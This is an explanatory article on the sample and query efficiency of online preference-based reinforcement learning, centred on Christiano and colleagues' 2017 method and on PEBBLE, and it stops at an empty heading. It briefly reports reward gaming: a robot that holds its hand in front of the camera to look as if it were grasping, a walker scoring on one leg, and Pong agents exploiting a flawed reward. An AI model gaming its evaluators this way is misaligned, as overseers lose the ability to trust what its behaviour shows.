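# Sample and query efficiency in online preference-based reinforcement learning

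## How an agent learns from comparisons, and what it costs

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, from judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula that scores every action with a number. Preference-based learning replaces it with a teacher, usually a person, who watches two short clips and picks the better one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. They treat reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a term familiar from language models, as a wider category that also includes ratings, corrections and other kinds of feedback, but note that the literature often uses the two names interchangeably.

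Training this way requires the agent to try things out in its environment and someone to answer questions about the results. A method can reduce the number of trials or questions needed without affecting the other, or it can reduce one by increasing the other.

### The setting

An agent interacts with its environment in environment steps, each consisting of one action and the environment's response to it. In a simulation of a two-legged walker, for example, the agent receives an observation at each step, such as the angles and speeds of the joints, and chooses an action, which is how hard to turn each joint. The simulator then computes the body's new position. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and in current work it is a neural network.

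In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment also hands back a number after each step, the reward $r_t$, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward received now.

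For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the function that produces $r_t$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which function would measure whether the table is clean. Engineers sometimes add sensors to help compute the reward. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) mentions accelerometers to detect a door opening and thermal cameras to track liquid being poured.

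A reward that looks sensible can still pay for the wrong behaviour. When Lee and colleagues trained the walker on its standard benchmark reward, it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons in place of that reward, they got it to walk on both. (The humans were the authors themselves, so this is a demonstration more than a test of ordinary users.)

Another way around the problem is to have the agent imitate demonstrations. That requires someone who can perform the task, which is difficult when the agent's body has many joints and isn't shaped like a human's. A teacher who compares clips only has to recognise good behaviour.

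### The loop

The simplest use of a human would be to have them score every step. Christiano and colleagues rule this out on cost, since deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their solution, now the standard one, is to have the teacher judge a small sample and to train a second network, the reward model, to predict rewards for everything else. For the walker, the procedure runs like this:

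1. The policy moves the walker for a while, and the program stores the observations and actions.
2. The program picks two segments from that experience, each typically a second or two long.
3. The teacher watches both clips and says which is better, or that they are equally good. This is one query. Christiano and colleagues also let people answer "can't tell", and threw those answers away.
4. The program adjusts the reward model until its predicted rewards fit the answers collected so far.
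5. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the predicted reward as if it were the real one.
6. The improved policy goes back to step 1 and produces new behaviour to ask about.

When an agent is learning to walk, its policy is close to random in the first rounds, so the teacher compares two clips of it falling over. The teacher's answers begin to provide information about how to walk later, when the clips show two gaits.

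The timing varies between implementations. Lee and colleagues hold a session of several queries at regular intervals, with ordinary training in between. Christiano and colleagues run acting, querying and reward-model fitting in parallel, so the agent never waits for a human. Either way, every update of the reward model changes the objective that the policy is trained to maximize. Kaufmann and colleagues list this changing objective among the difficulties specific to the setting, and it strongly affects which learning algorithms work well in step 5.

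### From answers to rewards

Step 4 needs a link between rewards, which are numbers, and answers, which are choices. Nearly all the deep-learning work on the problem takes it from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Write $\hat r$ for the predicted reward and add it up over each segment $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is

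$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$ of the segment. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points gives the odds of one beating the other.

Suppose the reward model gives the first segment a total of 3 and the second a total of 2. Then

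$$\hat P = \frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^2} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

The fit is scored with the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons in the dataset $\mathcal D$:

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)\in\mathcal D} \Big( y(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + y(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

The label $y$ puts all its weight on the preferred segment, or half on each for a tie. If the teacher prefers the first segment, as predicted, this comparison adds $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. If the teacher prefers the second, it adds about 1.31, and a tie adds about 0.81. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the two totals also depends on the answer. An expected answer pushes the totals apart with a slope of magnitude 0.27, while a surprising one pushes them the other way with a slope of magnitude 0.73. Fitting the reward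 model is therefore ordinary two-class classification, but only the rewards inside the classifier are used to train the policy.

Comparisons leave two things out of what the reward model learns. The first is the absolute level of the reward, because totals of 103 and 102 give the same 0.73. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that preferences determine the hidden rewards only up to such shifts, and that this breaks the usual algorithms that estimate values directly from observed rewards. In practice, Christiano and colleagues rescale the predicted rewards to a fixed mean and spread before using them.

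A comparison also doesn't show which steps earned the reward. A total of 3 may come from one excellent step or from thirty passable ones. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) describes the signal as a single bit with no direct information about individual steps. In the simulated robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, a segment covered 15 to 60 steps, so a comparison yielded at most about one bit, where a written reward function would have supplied 30 to 120 numbers for the two segments. The reward model has to infer the missing detail from the overlap between many comparisons, which is a good part of why it needs so many.

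The Bradley-Terry formula is also an assumption about the teacher, and real people depart from it.

### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse

Learning is online if the agent keeps gathering experience during training, and offline if it doesn't. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) updates the policy from data that the current policy has just produced, then discards the data. An off-policy algorithm such as SAC (soft actor-critic) keeps past data in a replay buffer, so it can also learn from what earlier versions of the policy did.

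Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separate the resulting cases:

| Case | Data behind each update | New environment steps during training |
|---|---|---|
| Online, on-policy | Fresh data from the current policy | Yes |
| Online, off-policy | Replay buffer with data from current and earlier policies | Yes |
| Offline | Fixed dataset, possibly from an unknown policy | None |

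The table has no row for offline on-policy learning because, after the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, therefore treats offline learning as the extreme case of off-policy learning.

*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) draws the line between online and offline learning differently. It classifies both SAC and PEBBLE, the replay-based method of Lee and colleagues, as "offline" because they train on examples saved in a buffer. But the agent in PEBBLE keeps collecting new steps throughout training, and a reader who took the label literally would assume it needed none. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls such algorithms "online" because they alternate between improving a policy and gathering data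 with it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), which studies the truly offline problem, also lists PEBBLE and its successors as online. The table's usage is more helpful here because it shows whether a method needs new interaction during training.

### Two budgets and a third item

Sample efficiency is how few environment steps a method needs to reach a given performance. Query efficiency, which many papers call feedback efficiency, is how few queries it needs to get there. Xu and colleagues count the two separately in their theory, because comparisons come from human workers and often cost more than exploration. Put together, the cost of a training run is

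$$C = N_{\text{steps}}\, c_{\text{step}} + N_{\text{queries}}\, c_{\text{query}} + C_{\text{compute}}$$

where each $c$ is a price per unit. The last term covers the computing that goes into learning from the data, as opposed to gathering them. It deserves its own place because a method can save steps by squeezing more updates out of each one.

Most studies fix the number of queries in advance and don't penalize the agent for making them. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) instead includes a penalty in the learning problem. In one simple setting, the agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, and each request for a comparison subtracts $c$ from its reward. The agent is meant to ask only when its two best options look close.

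The effort a query takes depends on the type of feedback and the length of the clips. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares methods that learn from ratings with methods that learn from preferences, at the same nominal feedback budget, and notes that a person has to assess two trajectories for a comparison but only one for a rating. The preference-based methods in those experiments therefore required twice as much viewing. Longer clips also take longer to judge.

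Christiano and colleagues published enough detail to put numbers on the prices, at least for 2017. Training an agent on an Atari game took about a day on a rented machine, or roughly 25 dollars. Five thousand answers took about five hours of human time, or roughly 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. They ran these agents for 50 million steps. If the whole computing bill counts towards the steps, a million steps cost about 50 cents and a thousand queries about 7.20 dollars. One query then cost as much as 14,400 steps, and anyone with money to save should have started with the queries. (They thought the scope for saving was already shrinking, given that non-expert feedback cost about as much as computing.)

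On a physical robot, the relative costs reverse. The robot cannot run faster than real time, and at 10 steps per second a million steps take about 28 hours of continuous motion. Even if an hour of robot time costs only as much as an hour of the teacher's, which is surely an underestimate, the million steps cost about 200 dollars, while the thousand queries still cost 7.20. A query then costs the same as only 36 steps. This estimate excludes repairs and the person who sets the robot upright after each fall. Levine and colleagues name robotics among the fields where gathering experience is expensive, and autonomous driving among those where it is dangerous. An expert teacher, such as a surgeon, would narrow the gap somewhat because their time costs more than the minimum wage.

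### Efficiency as a curve

Performance depends on both the number of queries and the number of environment steps, so a claim such as "learns from 700 queries" is incomplete without the number of steps and the final performance. Lee and colleagues report their results more usefully, plotting performance against environment steps with a separate curve for each query budget (400, 700 and 1,400 on the locomotion tasks). They include the 10,000 steps that the agent takes before the first query.

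The shape of these curves follows from the training loop. With too few queries, the reward model is wrong in places, and past some point further steps only make the policy better at a mistaken goal. If the reward model is good but there are too few steps, the policy has not yet learned to optimize it. The benefit of adding queries is therefore limited by the number of steps, and vice versa.

Which of two methods is more efficient can therefore depend on the prices of steps and queries. For example, method A might reach the target performance with 500,000 steps and 1,400 queries, and method B with a million steps and 400 queries. At the Atari prices above, A costs about 10.30 dollars and B about 3.40. On the robot, A costs about 110 dollars and B about 203. A is cheaper only when a query costs less than 500 steps, because it uses 1,000 more queries than B to save 500,000 steps.

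## Why the original on-policy method needs so much data

Most later work on the problem starts from the method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. It needed little feedback from the teacher by the standards of its day, but a great deal of experience. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 answers, which took a person less than an hour to give, and about 70 hours of simulated experience.

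### The method in detail

Acting, querying and fitting the reward model run in parallel as separate processes. Christiano and colleagues updated the policy with on-policy algorithms, using trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the simulated robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the policy's reward is the average of their rescaled predictions. Each network leaves out about 37% of the comparisons (a fraction 1/e) to check for overfitting, so with 700 comparisons it trains on about 440. To choose questions, the program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and shows the teacher the ones on which the networks' predictions differ most.

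Christiano and colleagues also changed the Bradley-Terry formula slightly. People make occasional mistakes even on obvious pairs, so they assumed a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random. The predicted probability $\hat P$ becomes

$$\hat P' = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

Under the plain formula, an accidental wrong answer on an obvious pair has a probability close to zero, so fitting it distorts the rewards a good deal. With the correction, every answer has a probability of at least 5%.

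The labelling rate falls during training. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons show an untrained policy, and after that the rate is proportional to

$$\frac{2\times 10^6}{T + 2\times 10^6}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps so far, so it has halved after 2 million steps. For Atari, 500 of the 5,500 comparisons come before training starts, and the constant is 5 million instead of 2 million. This schedule delivers about half of the remaining 5,000 in the first 10 to 12 million of the 50 million steps, and by the end the teacher answers at about a tenth of the initial rate. The idea is to have a decent reward model early while keeping some answers for the behaviour that appears later.

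Christiano and colleagues also removed hints about the goal from the environments. In the standard versions of several robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so an agent can learn that falling is bad without ever seeing a reward. They removed those endings and blacked out the score on the Atari screens. The teacher's answers were then the agent's only source of information about the goal, so the query counts reflect all the guidance it received.

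### What the answers achieved

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers came close to agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers worked clearly better. People had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped the agent more than the bonus for standing in the true reward.

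With 1,400 scripted answers, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before success. The conference version of the paper adds that the cause may instead be a difference in reward scale or the bonus they used for random behaviour.

The seven Atari games were harder. Here the human teachers gave 5,500 answers per game.

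| Game | Result compared with reinforcement learning on the real score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or nearly matched with 3,300 scripted answers |
| Seaquest | Nearly matched with scripted answers, but learned more slowly |
| Q*bert | Nearly matched with scripted answers, but more slowly; with human answers the agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders | Never matched with scripted answers, though the agent often passed the first level |
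| Breakout | Never matched; the agent reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough scripted answers |
| Enduro | Slow with scripted answers; with human answers the agent beat the standard algorithm |

In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that steers at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the real score gives it little to learn from, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, short clips may be confusing to watch. On most of the games, a set of human answers was often about as useful as a set of scripted answers 40% smaller, so 5,500 human answers would match about 3,300 scripted ones.

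The results from human feedback are weaker evidence than those from scripted feedback. Each human-feedback curve shows a single run, while the scripted curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. On two of the robot tasks, the human feedback came from an author.

The new behaviours, such as the backflip, also relied on feedback from the authors. DeepMind (2017), whose researchers did the work jointly with OpenAI, announced that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was enough in some cases, and included backflips among the behaviours. The paper supports that figure for the easier robot tasks, where 700 answers take 35 to 58 minutes at the contractors' rate of 3 to 5 seconds each, but the backflip's 900 answers would take at least 45 minutes. That still compares well with the two hours OpenAI's researchers spent writing a reward function for the same trick, which by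 their own account gave a less elegant result.

### How much of the experience the teacher judged

The abstract of the paper says that the teacher judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The version of the abstract on the conference website, also by Christiano and colleagues, says about 0.1%. The Atari settings make it possible to check. Each clip lasts 25 steps, so 5,500 pairs contain

$$5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25 = 275{,}000$$

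steps, or 0.55% of 50 million. The lower figure would correspond to 1,000 pairs.

The teacher saw a larger share of the agent's experience for the new behaviours. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes, about 1.1% of the agent's 70 hours of experience. In one variant of Enduro, the agent learned to keep level with other cars from roughly 1,300 queries and 4 million frames. The teacher saw about 1.6% of those frames if the clips were the usual length.

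A small share means less work for the teacher, but the share also shrinks when a method uses more environment steps, because steps are the denominator. A method that needed the same 5,500 answers but only 5 million steps would score ten times worse on this measure, even though it would be plainly better. Christiano and colleagues also claim that learning a reward model cuts human interaction by about three orders of magnitude. On Atari, the saving is a factor of about 180 if one counts the steps a person looked at, and about 9,000 if one counts answers against steps, so the claim is reasonable as a rough middle.

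### Why it takes so many environment steps

At 15 steps per second, 50 million Atari steps amount to about 926 hours of play, or almost 39 days. Training on the game's true score would still require much of this play because of how on-policy algorithms learn.

Both TRPO and A2C are policy gradient methods. They estimate in which direction to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that the expected return goes up, and move a little way in that direction. In its basic form, the estimate is an average over sampled steps:

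$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - b(s_t)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $Q$ is the return that followed, and $b$ is a baseline, usually a network's estimate of the expected return from that situation. An action becomes more likely if its return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

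The gradient estimate is noisy because $Q$ includes everything that happens after the action, most of which has little to do with it. Suppose a policy goes left or right with equal probability, where going left earns one extra point and the rest of the episode adds luck with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the parameter is the log-odds of going left, the true gradient is 0.25, but a single sample has a standard deviation of about 5. Averaging 400 samples reduces the noise to the size of the gradient, and reducing it to a tenth of that takes 40,000. A real policy has thousands of parameters and makes hundreds of decisions per episode.

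*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how accurate the gradient estimates are in practice for TRPO and its relative PPO. It approximated the true gradient with 10 million steps and compared it with estimates from 2,000 steps, a typical amount per update. On a simulated humanoid, the estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient, and in some cases the correlation was zero or negative. The estimates also got worse as training went on. One likely reason is that steps from the same episode are related, so the number of independent samples is closer to the number of episodes, which falls during training. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a batch of 2,000 steps contains two episodes.

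The agents still improved, so a poor estimate doesn't make learning impossible. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) found that, on a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the better-performing configurations had less accurate gradients. The link between gradient noise and the number of steps is weaker than the formula suggests, but noise does seem to increase the amount of data needed. A finite batch rarely matches the policy's probabilities exactly. For example, a policy that goes left half the time may go left seven times in ten tries. *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (2023) describes a method that reduced this mismatch by deliberately taking actions that had come up too rarely, and it made on-policy algorithms more data-efficient.

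#### Each batch serves once

The formula holds only if the current policy produced the samples. Each update changes the policy, so the plain version of the method needs fresh experience for the next update, as *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics* (2019) notes. With the A2C settings for Atari, sixteen copies of the game each run for 5 steps, and the algorithm updates the policy from those 80 steps and then discards them. It does this 625,000 times in 50 million steps.

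The algorithm can correct for old data by weighting each sample by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce it. But when one correction covers a whole sequence of actions, the weights for each action multiply. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 50 actions, the sequence gets a weight of about 117, and if it is 10% less likely, about 0.005. A few samples then dominate the average. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) gives unstable weights like these as the reason reusing old data goes wrong when the new policy has moved too far from the old one.

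TRPO limits the distance. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, solve the following problem at each update:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta$$

The fraction is the correction weight for one action, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the new action probabilities differ from the old. The limit $\delta$ lets the algorithm take a larger step safely from one batch, but the next update still needs new samples from the new policy. Schulman and colleagues also describe a variant with less noise for the same number of return estimates. It returns to the same situation several times and tries different actions there, which typically only works in simulation because a physical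 robot can't return to the moment before a fall and try a different step.

#### The target keeps moving

Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms despite this waste because they wanted algorithms that tolerate a changing objective, and policy gradients had already worked in an imitation-learning method with the same difficulty. Discarding old data keeps outdated rewards from accumulating, since each batch gets its rewards from a recent version of the reward model. Lee and colleagues later showed with PEBBLE that a program can instead keep the old steps and recompute their rewards.

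On-policy training protects the policy from stale rewards, but it doesn't recover the steps used to train on an earlier target. Suppose the first answers lead the walker's reward model to give high reward for an upright torso, and later answers lead it to give even higher reward for moving forward. The policy may have spent a million steps learning to stand still. It now has to unlearn part of that, and the baseline $b$, which the algorithm fitted to the old rewards, is inaccurate until it adjusts to the new ones.

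On Atari, the reward function that the policy was optimizing changed more or less continuously. The reward model typically trained on one answer for every ten environment steps, or eight answers between consecutive policy updates. A full run involved about 5 million such training passes over 5,500 answers, so the reward model trained on each answer about 900 times on average, while the policy learned from each environment step once.

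A changing reward also requires more exploration. TRPO relies on its limit $\delta$ to keep the policy from settling too early on one behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that this may not be enough when the reward changes, because a settled policy no longer takes the actions that would score well under the new reward. They added a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices, which was the only TRPO setting they adjusted, and the extra random actions also required more steps. Even so, training on learned rewards tended to be less stable than training on the true reward, although average performance was similar.

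### Why it takes so many queries

An answer reaches its ceiling of one bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. When one outcome has probability $p$, the information is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.9$ this is about 0.47 bits. The 900 "bits" that OpenAI reports for the backflip are therefore an upper limit, and answers that were 90% predictable would have carried about 420. (Ties raise the ceiling to about 1.6 bits, but only if they make up a third of the answers.)

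Mistakes further reduce the information in each answer. If the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, 5% of the answers are wrong, and even a perfectly chosen question yields at most 0.71 bits about the true preference. Seven hundred answers then yield about 500 bits at best. The reward model for the robots has two hidden layers of 64 units each, with 4,096 weights connecting those two layers alone. So few answers can't determine that many weights, which is why Christiano and colleagues needed the held-out comparisons and a penalty on large weights.

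#### One verdict for the whole clip

The loss function shows why it is hard to relate a verdict on a clip to the steps that earned it, which Abdelkareem and colleagues call a general challenge of the field. If the teacher prefers the first clip, then under the plain Bradley-Terry formula

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)} = -(1-\hat P), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)} = 1-\hat P$$

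Neither expression depends on $t$, so training pushes up the predicted reward for a stumble in the middle of the preferred clip as strongly as for the good strides around it. Only other comparisons, in which similar stumbles appear in losing clips, can correct this.

Single-step clips would remove the ambiguity. Christiano and colleagues tried them on the robots with the same 700 scripted answers, and performance was much worse on some tasks. Matching the results from normal clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. A pair of single-step clips covers 2 steps of experience, while a normal pair covers 30 to 120, so each answer provides information about far less behaviour.

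Very short clips do not save the teacher much time either, since people need a moment to understand what they are looking at. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, and Christiano and colleagues chose clips of 1 to 2 seconds, the shortest length at which judging time was still roughly proportional. Earlier work had asked people to compare whole trajectories. They estimated that short clips required about a hundred times as many comparisons as whole trajectories, but less than ten times as much human time.

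"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports an experiment in which the scripted teacher gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of a preference. On the robot tasks this worked much worse, even though a number contains more information, probably because reward sizes varied so much that the network had trouble predicting them. On Atari, neither kind of answer was consistently better. More information per answer therefore helps only if the reward model can learn from it.

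### Asking throughout training

In the paper's best-known experiment, Christiano and colleagues tested the timing of queries by giving the reward model the usual number of scripted answers, but all at the beginning of training. The results were poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, so they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

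The policy determines which situations the teacher sees. A beginner policy in Pong repeatedly misses the ball, so clips of its play give plenty of evidence that missing is bad but few examples of winning shots. The reward model learns the part of the goal that appears in the clips and extrapolates the rest. As the policy improves, it reaches situations the reward model has never trained on, and training pushes it toward those where the reward estimate is too high. Asking the teacher at that point to compare a clip of an endless rally with a clip of a won point would correct the error. Questions asked at the start couldn't correct it because neither kind of clip existed yet.

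It is hard to collect all the answers in advance, because some comparisons must cover behaviour the policy hasn't produced yet. Somebody therefore has to be available during training. Leaving all the comparisons until later doesn't work either, because the policy may learn something bad from an untrained reward model and never recover. To reduce this risk on Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on the first 500 comparisons before the policy started learning, even though clips of random behaviour are uninformative. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added expert demonstrations to the comparisons.

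On Atari, the original method discarded old answers as well as old experience. It trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 answers so that new ones would carry enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 answers, it had dropped 2,500 of them (45%), which had taken somebody hours to give. Those answers had already helped train the reward model earlier in the run, but a model that could use all the answers without giving new ones too little weight would presumably need fewer.

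Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement didn't reliably reduce the number needed either, and on some tasks it led to worse performance than choosing them at random. Asking more questions also doesn't help if the teacher can't see the mistake. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. More comparisons of the same kind would have rewarded the trick further. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

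### Had savings on labels run their course?

In their preprint, Christiano and colleagues claimed that saving on labels was already bringing diminishing returns, because they estimated that the Atari experiments cost $25 for computing and $36 for 5,000 labels. The conference version omits both the claim and the estimate.

At those prices, the claim is partly right. Halving the number of answers would save 18 of the 61 dollars, or 30%, and halving it again would save another 9. Even if the answers were free, computing would still cost 25 dollars, so cutting answers alone could reduce the total by at most about 59%. But the answers still cost more than the computing, and halving their number once would save more than halving the computing cost.

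In 2018, *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* described an independent attempt to rebuild the method. A Pong run took about 10 hours and cost about $5 on a rented machine. If the run used 3,300 human answers at the 2017 wage, they would cost about $24, nearly five times as much as the computing. The whole project used about $850 of computing over eight months, partly because training was so unstable. One set of settings that had seemed fine succeeded in only one run out of three. During development, computing may well be the main cost, because a scripted teacher can answer for free while a researcher looks for bugs. Once people give the answers, each repeated run needs new ones, because the clips come from that run's own policy.

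The estimate also assumes that anyone can answer in a few seconds at the minimum wage. If each comparison took a minute, 5,000 of them would take 83 hours and cost about 600 dollars, 24 times the computing bill. An expert paid 100 dollars an hour would cost 500 dollars even at the original speed. In either case, using fewer labels could still save a lot of money.

The calculation also leaves out performance. On Breakout, more answers raised the score from 20 to 50, but the agent still didn't do as well as one trained on the real score. For a task like that, a method that learns more from each answer could produce a better agent for the same money, which matters more than saving 18 dollars.

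The claim holds more strongly on a physical robot, where steps are the main constraint, than it did on Atari. The backflip took 70 hours of practice, which for a real robot would mean nearly three days of continuous jumping and falling.

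## Reusing past experience instead of discarding it

PEBBLE (Lee et al.) keeps every environment step and learns from it many times, whereas the original method used each step once. But each stored step includes a reward, which goes out of date whenever new preference answers change the reward model.

### How one step serves many updates

PEBBLE learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), which records four things about each step: the observation $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next observation $s'$. The records go into a replay buffer $\mathcal B$, and each update draws a random batch of them. One network, the critic, learns to predict $Q(s,a)$, the return that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Its loss is

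$$\mathbb E_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal B}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big], \qquad y = r + \gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\bar Q(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\big]$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slowly changing copy of the critic, which keeps the learning target $y$ from jumping after every update. The term with $\alpha$ is a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices, and it encourages exploration. The policy learns to pick actions that the critic scores highly, by minimizing

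$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B,\ a\sim\pi}\big[\alpha\log\pi(a|s) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The stored action appears only in $Q(s,a)$ in the first formula. It doesn't matter there which policy chose it, because pushing a joint with a given force from a given position has the same result. The current policy chooses all the other actions. As the overview *Reinforcement Learning* explains, this is why SAC can use old data without the correction weights that cause so much trouble in policy gradient methods.

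Suppose SAC keeps every environment step in its buffer and makes one update per step, each on 256 stored steps. In a run of a million steps, it then uses each step 256 times on average. Early steps are used far more often than later ones because they spend longer in the buffer. For a step collected at time $t$ in a run of $N$ steps, the expected number of uses is about $256\ln(N/t)$, which is 1,180 for step 10,000 and 27 for step 900,000. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) also notes that off-policy training tends to be less stable than on-policy training.

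### Stored rewards go stale

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a stored reward stays correct forever. In preference-based learning it is only the reward model's estimate at the time of storage. Suppose the program stored a step with a reward of 0.2, and later answers lead the reward model to score the same step at 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a next-state value of 5, the learning target should move from

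$$0.2 + 0.99\times 5 = 5.15 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.9 + 0.99\times 5 = 5.85$$

If the old label stays in place, the critic keeps training toward a target of 5.15 for that record. Similar steps collected later carry the new reward, so the buffer holds conflicting targets for similar steps. When nine in ten of these records are old, the critic settles near the average target of 5.22, and the new answers have a tenth of the effect they should have.

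After every update of the reward model, PEBBLE relabels all the stored steps by scoring them again and overwriting their rewards. This immediately corrects the stored reward of 0.2, but not the next-state value of 5, which comes from the critic. If the new model also scored every later step at 0.9, the next-state value should be $0.9/(1-0.99) = 90$, ignoring the bonus for randomness. The critic approaches 90 gradually, as repeated updates carry the higher rewards back from each step to the one before it.

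### PEBBLE step by step

The settings below are those that Lee and colleagues used for their locomotion tasks.

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps, or roughly ten episodes, without a teacher. Its reward during this phase is for reaching unfamiliar situations.
2. The teacher compares several pairs of 50-step segments. Such a session takes place every 20,000 steps until the query budget runs out.
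3. The program fits an ensemble of three reward networks to all the answers so far. Each network's output lies between −1 and 1.
4. The program relabels the entire replay buffer with the new rewards.
5. The agent goes on acting, stores each new step with its predicted reward, and updates the critic and the policy with SAC until the next session.

The exploration phase aims to maximize the state entropy $\mathcal H(s) = -\mathbb E[\log p(s)]$, which is high when the agent's visits spread over many different situations. Nobody can compute $p(s)$ directly for a robot with many joints, so PEBBLE estimates how crowded a region is from distances. The reward for visiting $s$ is

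$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^k \rVert$$

where $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s$ among all the stored observations. A neighbour at distance 0.1 gives a reward of −2.3, and one at distance 2 gives 0.7 (before the program rescales the rewards by their spread). The agent therefore moves away from whatever it has already done. A pose can of course be new without being any use for walking, but at least the teacher's first clips differ from one another.

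The 10,000 steps from the exploration phase stay in the buffer and provide varied clips for the teacher. When the teacher's first answers arrive, relabelling replaces the exploration rewards on these steps with task rewards, so the policy can train on them too. An on-policy method can also start from the policy learned during exploration, but it has to discard the steps.

### Why reuse saves queries as well as steps

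Lee and colleagues argue that the poor sample efficiency of on-policy methods also makes them use feedback inefficiently. The two are linked because some questions have to wait until the policy improves, as the results for the Pong agents trained only on early answers showed. If the policy has barely changed between two sessions, the teacher compares much the same behaviour again. A learner that improves more in the 20,000 steps between sessions gives the teacher new behaviour to compare.

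Relabelling also lets each answer change the rewards of many stored steps. Suppose the teacher's answers at step 500,000 train the reward model to penalize dragging a leg. An on-policy agent has to drag its leg again before it can learn from this. PEBBLE lowers the reward of every step among the half million stored in which the agent dragged a leg, and the critic can start learning from all of them before the agent takes another step.

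### What the experiments found

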